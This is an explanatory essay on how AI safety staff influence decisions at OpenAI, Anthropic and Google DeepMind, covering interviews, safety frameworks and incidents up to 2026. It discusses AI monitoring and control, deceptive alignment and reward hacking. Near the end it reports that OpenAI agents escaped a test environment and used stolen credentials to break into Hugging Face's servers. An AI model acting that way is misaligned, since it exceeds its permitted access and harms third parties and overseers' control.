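# Building support for safety from inside AI companies: does it work as a career strategy?

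## How much power do safety staff have inside an AI company?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Each employs safety staff to reduce the risks of its models through research, testing, security or internal policy. Some study how models arrive at their answers, some test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and some build systems that monitor models in use.

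Some safety staff took the job because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe and think they can do more about it from inside. A few companies decide how the most powerful systems are built and released. Their employees know those systems, can work on them directly and can talk to the people who make the decisions, which few outsiders can do. Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He made a version of this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers career advice and runs a podcast. The interview was recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026. Asked to pitch working at his company, he said that company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on the technical work of making AI systems safe.

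The doubt about this strategy is that safety staff work for executives who have a product to ship and who can ignore them. How serious that is depends partly on what the employee hopes to change.

### Three targets of influence

An employee may want to change what goes into a model, what the company's leaders prioritise, or what the company supports in public policy.

Changes to the model are the most concrete of these. They include new training data, filters on what users can ask, and monitors that flag dangerous behaviour. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of a monitor that detects a user attempting a cybercrime and ends the exchange. Engineers can build such a monitor and measure how well it works, but it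 has to run inside a system that other teams own, so they need those teams' agreement.

Leaders set priorities for staffing, computing power, testing time, and which risks to test for. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grades its progress against them. The stated purpose is to create a "forcing function" for work that is otherwise hard to prioritise, because it requires several parts of the company to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial aims. Even a company with many safety-minded employees evidently expects such work to lose out to other priorities without some outside pressure on its schedule.

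Public policy covers the laws a company backs and what its representatives tell governments. Anthropic includes policy advocacy in its safety plans, reasoning that the overall risk depends on what every developer does and no single company can control it. Shah also listed talking to governments and advocacy, along with slowing or pausing development, among the things DeepMind might do if it was unprepared for a coming risk. The potential gain is large because a law also binds competitors, unlike a filter on one company's product.

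Influence over one of these does not bring influence over the others. An engineer who gets a monitor added to Gemini does not gain a say in Google's lobbying. Shah's pitch, read closely, is only about technical work. Safety staff's formal powers mostly concern model releases.

### Who decides at Google DeepMind

Asked whether his team could veto training or deploying a future AGI, Shah told 80,000 Hours that its role is advisory. The team can recommend against a launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it.

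Shah also said that he raises concerns with his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she takes the concern one level up and recommends that the company not launch the model. Dragan started out as head of safety and, at the time of the interview, co-led post-training for Gemini, the stage at which developers shape a trained model's behaviour before release. Her position helps because she has real power over the product, but it also means that the warning passes through someone who shares responsibility for finishing it.

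Shah disliked the question because he thought it assumes that safety staff are adversaries of their own company and need hard power to force the right decision on everyone else. He said this is not a good or healthy model of how a company should work. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the information they need to decide well.

This is a reasonable description of how expert advice works in most organisations, and it is adequate as long as bad decisions come from ignorance. It is much less reassuring if a chief executive understands the warning and launches anyway, because a rival is about to release something similar or because he judges the risk differently. People who ask for a veto are worried about this second situation, in which better information does not help. Staff whose advice the chief executive rejects can still resign or speak publicly, and that threat carries more weight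 if they are hard to replace, but it is not a power the company has given them.

Shah thinks an AI company needs a hard check from outside, in addition to advice from its employees. He considers written promises a weak restraint, because a company that wants to escape one will find a way. He would prefer third-party auditors who have enough access to examine a company's practices in detail and are free of the biases of people who work there. When the interviewer compared this to how central banks supervise commercial banks, Shah said it was almost exactly the model he wanted, though he was unsure whether the current political climate would allow it.

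A model must also pass narrower tests before launch. DeepMind tests each model for present-day harms, such as a willingness to help write a suicide note or incite violence, and Shah said the company will not launch a model whose results are bad enough. For the most dangerous capabilities, DeepMind may instead rely on tests of an earlier model or tests from a month before, because it sets its warning thresholds with a margin of safety and expects abilities to grow fairly smoothly. Safety staff who want more time for testing can push back against the launch schedule, but, as Shah put it, "it's not an infinite amount".

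Shah was speaking for himself, not for Google, but he was describing his own employer. His admission that the chief executive can overrule him is easy to believe, because it doesn't make the company look especially good. His view that this arrangement is healthy calls for more caution.

### Written rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

For the other two companies, the best evidence on formal authority is their published safety frameworks, the policies that tie test results on dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These show who signs off on a decision, but an insider's account is a better guide to what happens when someone objects.

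Anthropic comes closest to giving a member of staff a veto. Under the version of its policy in force from 8 July 2026, the company's own experts draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The officer's listed duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions and ensuring that safety work gets enough resources, but they don't include the company's positions on legislation. The sections on risk reports and governance don't explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, so it is unclear from them whether the officer's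 approval amounts to a veto.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a role in choosing the board, rank above the chief executive and the officer. They normally learn of a decision after those two have made it. They must approve the risk report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models make some of the risk unavoidable. According to Anthropic's log of changes, since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

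At least 200 ordinary employees at Anthropic see each final risk report without redactions. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on these complaints. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement contracts to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. These rules make it harder for leaders to hide a problem, but leaders still decide what to do about it. The rules can also change quickly, and Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

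OpenAI's arrangement looks more like the one Shah described. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs before release, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The group consists of leaders from different parts of the company, so a more junior researcher has to persuade the group first, and the group then has to persuade the leadership. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps this procedure and refers to the older framework for details of how deployment decisions are made.

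Part of OpenAI's board can stop a launch even if management objects. Jay Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee had the authority to delay a model's release over safety concerns. Safety staff can hope that the committee learns of their worries, but company leaders are the ones who brief it.

Leaders also control how the advisers are organised. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied it and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides agree that different senior staff are now responsible for each of these subjects, but disagree about whether a team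 still exists. It is hard to tell from outside whether the change has weakened the advice that the company's leaders receive. The formal procedure may also be changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the existing version to classify the company's Astra model.

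### Why advice can still matter

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he once suspected safety staff could achieve only what their company would have done anyway, which might seem to follow if they almost never have the last word. He reasoned roughly as an economist does about the stock market, where an obvious chance to make money rarely lasts because somebody takes it. He assumed that someone was already working on any safety measure that would earn the company money, and that nobody would allow one that wouldn't.

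Nanda now thinks this is badly wrong, because large companies are not "efficient markets" internally. Financial markets have many people whose job is to find and exploit neglected opportunities, but companies generally employ nobody to look across the entire organisation for useful work left undone, least of all on safety. Staff are busy, and machine learning has a culture of fixing current problems and distrusting predictions about later ones. Nanda considers this culture sensible in many settings but risky when a problem is subtle and its solution takes a long time to develop. As a result, some safety work that no one minds and some colleagues would welcome will happen very late or never unless the safety team does it.

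His point rests on his view of how large organisations make decisions. Beyond about a thousand people, he said, a company stops acting like one person with one goal. Different groups protect different interests, such as the speed of the product or the stability of the code, and busy decision-makers rely on advisers they trust. Leaders delegate many decisions to people well below them, who pass a decision up when it is important or when they cannot agree. A chief executive's power to overrule the safety team therefore doesn't affect the many decisions that never reach the chief executive.

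A few senior people on Nanda's team persuade executives and deal with the rest of the organisation, and the others supply them with research, evidence and working code. The team is largely free to choose what it works on, but getting the result into a released model is much harder.

Shah attributes that difficulty to the need for a model like Gemini to satisfy everyone with one set of weights (the numbers that training produces) and one system for running it. Shah said the model must meet around a hundred requirements, including following instructions, responding quickly, handling many languages and behaving safely. These requirements interact, so a change meant to improve safety can damage something apparently unrelated. DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, and some good ideas have to wait.

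Shah concludes that outsiders would do better to model AI companies as apathetic than as adversarial, though he does not think they are literally indifferent. He believes DeepMind's leaders care about safety, and pointed out that the company has paid for an AGI safety team for many years without having to. But a proposal that doesn't clearly explain what to do, and why it won't harm the other requirements, will usually fare no better than it would at a company that didn't care. Wiblin, the podcast's host, objected that such a fragile process must make it hard to respond to a new danger. Shah partly agreed, saying that filters outside the model are fairly quick to update but cannot solve every problem.

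The two accounts fit together well, but they are not independent. Nanda reports to Shah, and in the same interview he praised Shah as very influential in moving DeepMind in safer directions. Shah also gave evidence that persuasion has limits. DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. With perhaps one exception, he recalled, they named some advance in what AI could do, such as the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their answers suggest that the safety team has limited control over when colleagues start to worry. Its advice can still be useful, because someone has to have a workable measure ready when they do.

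Nanda's argument is also strongest for work that nobody opposes. A measure that delays a launch or makes the product noticeably worse will have opponents, and he says disputed decisions go up to someone senior enough to settle them. At that level, safety staff can again only make a recommendation.

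## How do safety staff get a measure adopted?

Safety staff's formal role is usually advisory, so they need leaders and product teams to agree to spend time, money or computing power on a safety measure. Nanda has had to learn how to get that agreement because part of his interpretability team now builds tools for the models that Google's customers use. He told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about how well a safety technique works, what side effects it has, and what it costs to implement and run.

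### Four tests for a safety technique

Decision-makers won't consider a technique effective unless they think the problem it solves is real. A defence against a danger they regard as science fiction won't meet that standard, however well it performs in experiments.

Side effects are any damage to the model's normal performance. A filter that blocks attempts at cybercrime must rarely go off during ordinary use, and Nanda said that research papers often don't check this.

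When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can interrupt far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a made-up example, a company runs a filter on a billion requests, of which 10,000 are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9,000 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones. That is roughly 111 harmless requests interrupted for every harmful one stopped, and fewer than 1% of the requests it flags are harmful.

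The same filter could look excellent in a paper. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, it would flag 900 harmful ones and one harmless one. Its flags would be far less reliable on real traffic, where only one request in 100,000 is harmful in this example. Improving the filter until it caught every harmful request would add 1,000 correct flags but would not reduce the million false ones. The error rate on harmless requests would have to fall to about nine in a million for even half of the flags to be correct.

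A product team that refuses this filter may still care a great deal about cybercrime. The arithmetic shows why catching 90% of attacks won't settle the matter, but it doesn't prove the team right, since a million interruptions could be justified if they prevent a catastrophe.

Safety measures vary widely in how much they cost to run. Adding safety examples to the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training, doesn't make the finished model more expensive to run. Having a second large language model read every request is very expensive. In the example, the company could save money by sending only the million flagged requests to the large model, but engineers would have to build and maintain another component.

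Nanda thinks people often forget how hard a safety measure can be to implement. He illustrated this with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified its internal representation of the bridge. If his team found the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini and amplified it, the extra computation would be tiny. But engineers would have to insert the change into a complicated system that they have optimised for other calculations, and every other team using the same code would have to work out whether it might break something. A new model architecture would be harder still, because it would also affect the people who run pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A separate program that only reads the model's output disrupts fewer colleagues' work and meets less resistance.

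Outside researchers are at a disadvantage because they can't see the company's code or some of the evaluations its staff rely on. Nanda advises them to produce work convincing enough that a company's safety team will spend its own time filling in the missing evidence. He praised two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, for talking to company staff throughout a project, which works better than seeking their attention after the research is finished.

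### Winning over the product team

A technique that passes these tests still needs someone to want it. Nanda looks for overlap between what colleagues care about today and what he thinks will matter for the safety of much more capable systems. One example is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers intended. This makes the model a worse product, and tools against it may later help with more dangerous kinds of misbehaviour. Nanda argues that safety work other than evaluations is probably bad safety work if it doesn't make models more useful, because the point of safety is to have models that do what people want.

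Nanda no longer believes that a company will find every profitable safety measure by itself. When a problem starts to hurt the product, he expects the company to rush out a fix using the most familiar method, usually more fine-tuning data. He doubts that this would work against a model that deceives its developers, and wants people to test alternatives before they need them. He also accepts that some work improves models without making them safer. He judges a project by whether it advances safety more than it advances general capability. This test is sensible, but staff will find it hard to apply impartially because projects that improve the product are also the easiest to get approved.

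Once a technique has an immediate use, other people have their own reasons to push for it. Nanda values their support even if their goals have little to do with safety. Their use of the technique produces data and experience, and gives engineers a chance to make it cheaper. It also sets a precedent and puts the necessary infrastructure in place. Later the safety team can ask for a small addition to something the company already does, which is much easier than asking for a new component.

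Safety staff are more likely to get a measure adopted if they build it before asking, so that the product team only has to check the result. A busy engineer can accept a finished code change far more readily than a request to spend weeks building something on the safety team's word that it is a good idea.

This is also how most of Nanda's team can contribute while leaving office politics to a few senior colleagues. Wiblin told Nanda that Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, thought many technical people had joined AI companies hoping to influence management without having the time or skills for it. Nanda partly agreed. He said that joining a company simply because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but that a person with a plan can do much better. The plan can be modest. For example, DeepMind's AGI safety team recently set up a small engineering group to speed up everyone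 else's research, and Nanda considers it one of the team's more valuable investments.

Nanda recommends that senior safety staff become neutral technical advisers whom decision-makers trust. He thinks Shah's influence at DeepMind comes largely from working this way. The role takes a lot of time away from research. Nanda wants DeepMind's safety team to call out scaremongering, so that executives pay attention when the team reports something actually worrying. Some safety researchers believe instead that nobody will listen unless they present everything as dangerous.

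Shah told 80,000 Hours that catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own with disastrous results, probably won't happen but is plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it. A sceptical executive may well find him easier to trust than someone who predicts doom.

An adviser can earn trust by being right or by being agreeable, and it is hard to tell which when the catastrophe in question has never happened. The incentives also favour dismissing fears, because confirming one may delay a launch, while dismissing it has no immediate downside for the company. Nanda's advice is sound for someone whose judgement holds up under that pressure, but he admits that he finds it a bit hard to keep a very different outlook from the people around him.

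### What makes a risk argument legible

A legible risk argument is one that a busy decision-maker can check and act on without sharing the speaker's worldview. Suppose a researcher tells an executive that advanced AI may learn to deceive its makers, that she puts the chance of disaster at 20%, and that the company should therefore slow down. The executive can do little but agree or disagree. Suppose she instead reports the model's success on hacking tasks designed by the company's own security experts, names a safeguard that would block such attacks, and shows that the safeguard rejected almost no ordinary requests in a trial. The executive can ask the security experts whether the tasks were realistic, look at the trial and approve the safeguard.

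Nanda refuses to state his probability of disaster in public. He said the question depends on geopolitics, economics and hardware as well as machine learning, and that being good at interpretability doesn't make him an authority on it. He also thinks the number would change few decisions, because powerful AI could plausibly arrive soon or much later, and people should prepare for both.

Shah made a related point when 80,000 Hours asked him why he doesn't put his effort into slowing AI down. He thinks the main obstacle to a global pause is disagreement about whether AI will take over the world, and that good evidence would do most to settle it. He borrowed a distinction from the blogger Scott Alexander between symmetric weapons, such as a frightening speech, which help win an argument whether or not the claim is true, and asymmetric ones, such as a well-designed experiment, which work better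 for true claims. People who disagree can work on an experiment together because each expects it to prove them right.

Almost all the DeepMind researchers in Shah's surveys credited advances in AI with changing their minds about safety, which suggests that argument alone persuades few people. But he didn't report how many people answered, and someone who credits GPT-4 may have understood its significance only because of arguments they had heard years before. The surveys would mostly miss that earlier influence.

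The need for legible evidence also makes it easier to win support for addressing some dangers than others. Staff can test whether a model can break into a computer, but it is much harder to produce convincing evidence about a future model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Nanda expects many problems of this sort to show warning signs in testing. If he is wrong, the most serious risk could also be the hardest to explain to an executive.

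### "Managed crises" and the trouble with promises

If colleagues change their minds when they see what a model can do, it makes sense to agree in advance on which abilities should alarm them. Nanda thinks safety frameworks help in this way. People often say that policy changes only after a crisis, and he would like frameworks to create "managed crises" before anyone gets hurt. A framework can set a warning level below the threshold at which safeguards must be in place. When a model reaches it, the safety team can demand attention for a reason everyone has already accepted.

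Nanda's example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which triggered DeepMind's early warning for helping people carry out cyberattacks. He said there was then "a lot of energy and interest" in developing safeguards before the more dangerous threshold was reached. Interest doesn't show that a safeguard was added to the product, and he is praising his own employer's policy, but the benefit he describes is realistic. Engineers who are trying to unblock a launch tend to produce shallower solutions than engineers who have had time to prepare, and his team is free to start on a problem six or twelve months before others consider it urgent. A framework can also cover risks that are still mostly theoretical. DeepMind's now includes deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

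The scheme relies on leaders respecting the threshold when a model crosses it. Shah, who considers written promises a weak restraint, told 80,000 Hours that making them binding would often be a mistake. Two or three years earlier, many people in the field wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety, so the models could help with safety research. Opinion has since shifted towards removing such writing, because it might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or reveal the safeguards it would need to evade. A company that had bound itself to the old advice would now have to follow a bad policy.

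Shah also argued, before Anthropic revised its framework in 2026, that promises meant to bind a company don't do so. The framework's first version repeatedly used the word "commit", and later versions softened many of those passages. Shah thought the softening was right and the original wording a mistake. The 2026 revision mostly dropped the term. Google's first framework never used the word, which critics took as a sign of weakness, but Shah considers that framework a more accurate guide to what the company would do.

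Wiblin objected that people make commitments because they expect to face temptation, and that outsiders who don't trust a company need something specific to hold it to. Shah's examples don't really answer these objections. They show that a company should avoid promising particular research methods, but they are less persuasive against a promise to have adequate safeguards before releasing a dangerous model.

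Nanda needs less from a framework than these outsiders do, because a threshold can prompt useful work inside a company even if leaders can change it later. It becomes much less useful if they raise it whenever a model gets close. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that the standard for a worrying result on weapons of mass destruction had risen along with the model's abilities. Shah replied that DeepMind had made its tests more rigorous and improved its understanding of how someone might misuse a model. He conceded that this is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts. Safety staff who want to hold leaders to a threshold face the same problem, because there will often be a respectable technical reason to revise it.

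### Less favourable conditions

Nanda and Shah work for a company that has long funded AGI safety research. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed an earlier group with a similar job outside that field, technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. They found a gap between companies' stated policies and their practices. The workers struggled to make ethics a priority in companies focused on product launches. Their companies rewarded progress on numerical metrics, and ethical improvements were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations cut workers off from the knowledge and relationships they relied on. Raising an ethical problem therefore carried considerable personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

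These interviews took place before AI companies began publishing safety frameworks and concerned AI ethics in general, so we can't infer from them how safety staff fare today. They do support Nanda's emphasis on measured results and finished code, which suit a company that runs on metrics and launch dates. But neither protects much against a reorganisation that breaks up a coalition or removes a senior ally.

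In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered an even less promising workplace. He imagined a rushed company that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. These employees have little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to let them continue their work than to fire them.

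That limits them to measures that need few resources and are very easy for others to comply with, since the company will reverse anything that makes someone else's work harder. A measure can be as complicated as they like if only their own team has to deal with the complexity. Shlegeris thought ten really thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from the company's models, assuming a startup culture in which people are fairly free to build what they want. They could also collect evidence of danger to win more support, and use research by the many concerned people outside the company.

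Commenting on the essay, Shah was much more pessimistic. His biggest objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's workflow harder. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating the complexity of the systems such companies run. Even finding out what is going on means bothering colleagues, he argued, because information spreads poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed. He wrote that engineers get something just barely working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it needs to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

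Shlegeris answered that Shah was relying too heavily on his experience of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. Shlegeris was thinking mainly of models used inside the company. That is a fair distinction, but Hatfield-Dodds's agreement suggests that the problem isn't unique to Google. Shlegeris accepted that some of the ten would need more hustle and political savvy than safety researchers usually have. Shah doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would accomplish much.

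They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the group having 3% of the company's total. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the essay's ideas, explained that ten people among roughly a thousand researchers might expect 1%, but that he had argued for more because many of their requests would be obviously reasonable. Shah also started from 1% but lowered it to about 0.3%, reasoning that safety staff don't need unusually large amounts of computing power and that the company presumably values their work less than its other researchers' work. Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that a careless company would give 3% to people working on a problem it didn't care about.

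All of these figures are guesses about an imaginary company, and the tenfold difference matters less than it appears to, because Shah thinks a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. Getting colleagues to put up with the work is the more serious constraint. Shah thought the ten might be able to review the company's internal use of its models after the fact, which would inconvenience some people, but probably not much. He thought this would be easier to introduce if the reviews also produced analyses the company found useful.

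## Which company decisions have staff changed, and which have they not?

Shah and Shlegeris were arguing about a hypothetical company that might give its safety staff 3% or 0.3% of its computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which was set up to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The team reportedly never received the promised computing power.

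### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, until they reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". On the day the article appeared, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research.

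Leike was senior, ran the team and could point to a public promise, yet years of private argument didn't get him what he wanted. His resignation drew attention to the problem but didn't save the team.

OpenAI may have had other reasons for closing the team. Sutskever had announced his own departure a few days earlier, so the team had lost both its leaders within a week. According to Fortune (2024), he had also led the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, which probably made it harder for him to ask Altman for scarce chips. But OpenAI had promised the team that computing power, and a quarrel with one of its leaders was a poor reason to withhold it.

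### The staff revolt of November 2023

Senior staff began the attempt to remove Altman by persuading the board. Memos by Sutskever, Dario Amodei (who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic) and others recorded alleged deceptions by Altman. Some board members took these memos as proof against him, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid".

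Most of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back, and more than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Ponders How to Crush Staff Revolt*. They could have followed him to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, which had offered him a job. The board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive.

This is the clearest example of staff leverage, the pressure employees can exert because they are hard to replace and can leave or speak publicly. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it would have had little left to govern if nearly everyone had resigned. The board also faced pressure from investors. Those with billions of dollars at stake hoped for Altman's return, The Information reported in briefings alongside *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. Many employees owned a stake in the company, so they had financial as well as personal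 reasons to sign.

The episode complicates the hope that staff leverage will make companies safer, because a few insiders had persuaded the board to act and a much larger group of insiders reversed its decision. The board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, so the staff letter wasn't a rejection of safety. But it suggests that a board committee with the power to delay a launch could struggle to use that power if most employees disagreed.

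### Anthropic's promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards that a model's abilities required. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, explaining that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful competitors may take the lead.

It isn't clear that safety staff lost an argument here. The Responsible Scaling Officer helps propose every amendment, so at least one senior employee responsible for safety supported this one. The researchers below that officer may have been divided. Shah, at a rival company, had already argued against promises of this kind.

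If a company has promised in advance to stop, its staff don't have to win the argument again when a valuable model is ready and a competitor is close behind. Employees who joined Anthropic because of the pledge have still lost that protection. Anthropic says it may still slow down or hold back, but those employees would now have to persuade it to do so.

### Why some researchers are hard to ignore

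Staff have had more visible success in 2026, partly because frontier AI companies depend on researchers who can improve their best models, and very few people can. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the most sought-after researchers had pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their contracts often let them take ownership of their shares on favourable terms, and company rules leave them largely free to post their opinions online. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

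Some officials find this influence irritating. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to make a deal with the Pentagon. The source's complaint is useful evidence because the source had no reason to flatter the researchers, but a frustrated negotiator may exaggerate how much staff constrain a company.

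Most safety staff probably have less leverage than these descriptions suggest. A company that loses a leading model-builder may fall behind a competitor within months, while the harm from losing a safety researcher may not show for years. Safety staff have the most leverage when the model-builders share their worries. Their leverage could shrink if companies automate AI research, because researchers would then be easier to replace.

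### A political donation and two state bills

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, which supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. It is a super PAC, a type of US political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Some OpenAI employees saw the money as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, though Brockman said he had donated as a private individual.

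The argument took place largely on Slack, the company's messaging system. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported that in early June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post on OpenAI's political position. The published post said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later, Brockman told employees he felt terrible that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He had no plans to give more "at this time".

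The evidence that staff made a difference is stronger here than for the other apparent successes of 2026, because Brockman mentioned the effect on his colleagues in the message announcing his decision. He announced it in June, which rules out several later events as causes. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and employees pooled more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers published a letter against Leading the Future.

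Public hostility to Leading the Future could explain why Brockman reportedly withdrew his support. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a broad turn against AI and data centres that made any link to the group a liability. Brockman may also have had doubts. The second payment was due in the first quarter and hadn't arrived, and in May he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, which is probably right, though the alliance has an interest in saying so.

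The practical effect was modest. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The donation was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it was Brockman's money and his decision.

Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a bill in Illinois requiring greater transparency and, at the last moment, one in California requiring independent audits. If employees did help bring about this shift, that would be a larger achievement than stopping a donation.

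An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. People close to the AI companies said instead that executives have come to regard some regulation as inevitable and would rather shape it than fight it. OpenAI was also supporting two other bipartisan audit bills by September, after the attack on Hugging Face had made its safety practices a public issue.

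Each of these explanations is compatible with staff having had some influence. Employees test the models and tell executives what they find, so a company that responds to "its own technology" is partly responding to them. Staff may also have sped up a change that was coming anyway. Judging how much they contributed would require knowing when OpenAI's leaders changed their minds and what they had just heard.

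### The July letter and the training pauses

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the danger that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to control the resulting systems. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September.

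The signatories asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to stop. They argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed the letter. Support from such senior people made it harder for governments to dismiss, but it also makes the letter a poor test of whether staff can change their leaders' minds.

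In late September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary safety pledge with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The pledge commits companies to adequate safeguards, but the employees had wanted something more ambitious, a way to slow the whole industry at once.

OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training that summer. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) attributes this partly to the growing alarm that had produced the letter. The companies were also investigating cases where their models had acted without authorisation during hacking tests. In the most serious case, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers to find information they needed for a task.

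A company in that position has strong reasons to stop and investigate even if no employee has signed anything, because customers may leave, regulators may act and the next break-in may be worse. The incidents therefore explain the pauses better than the letter does, although worried staff may have affected how long the pauses lasted or what they covered. OpenAI's pause was short. On 28 August, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

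### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Korbak wrote in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

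OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust essential to its work. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report.

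The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he considered that communication his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her the access for recruiting and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about the company's ability to monitor Astra and warned that their dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak.

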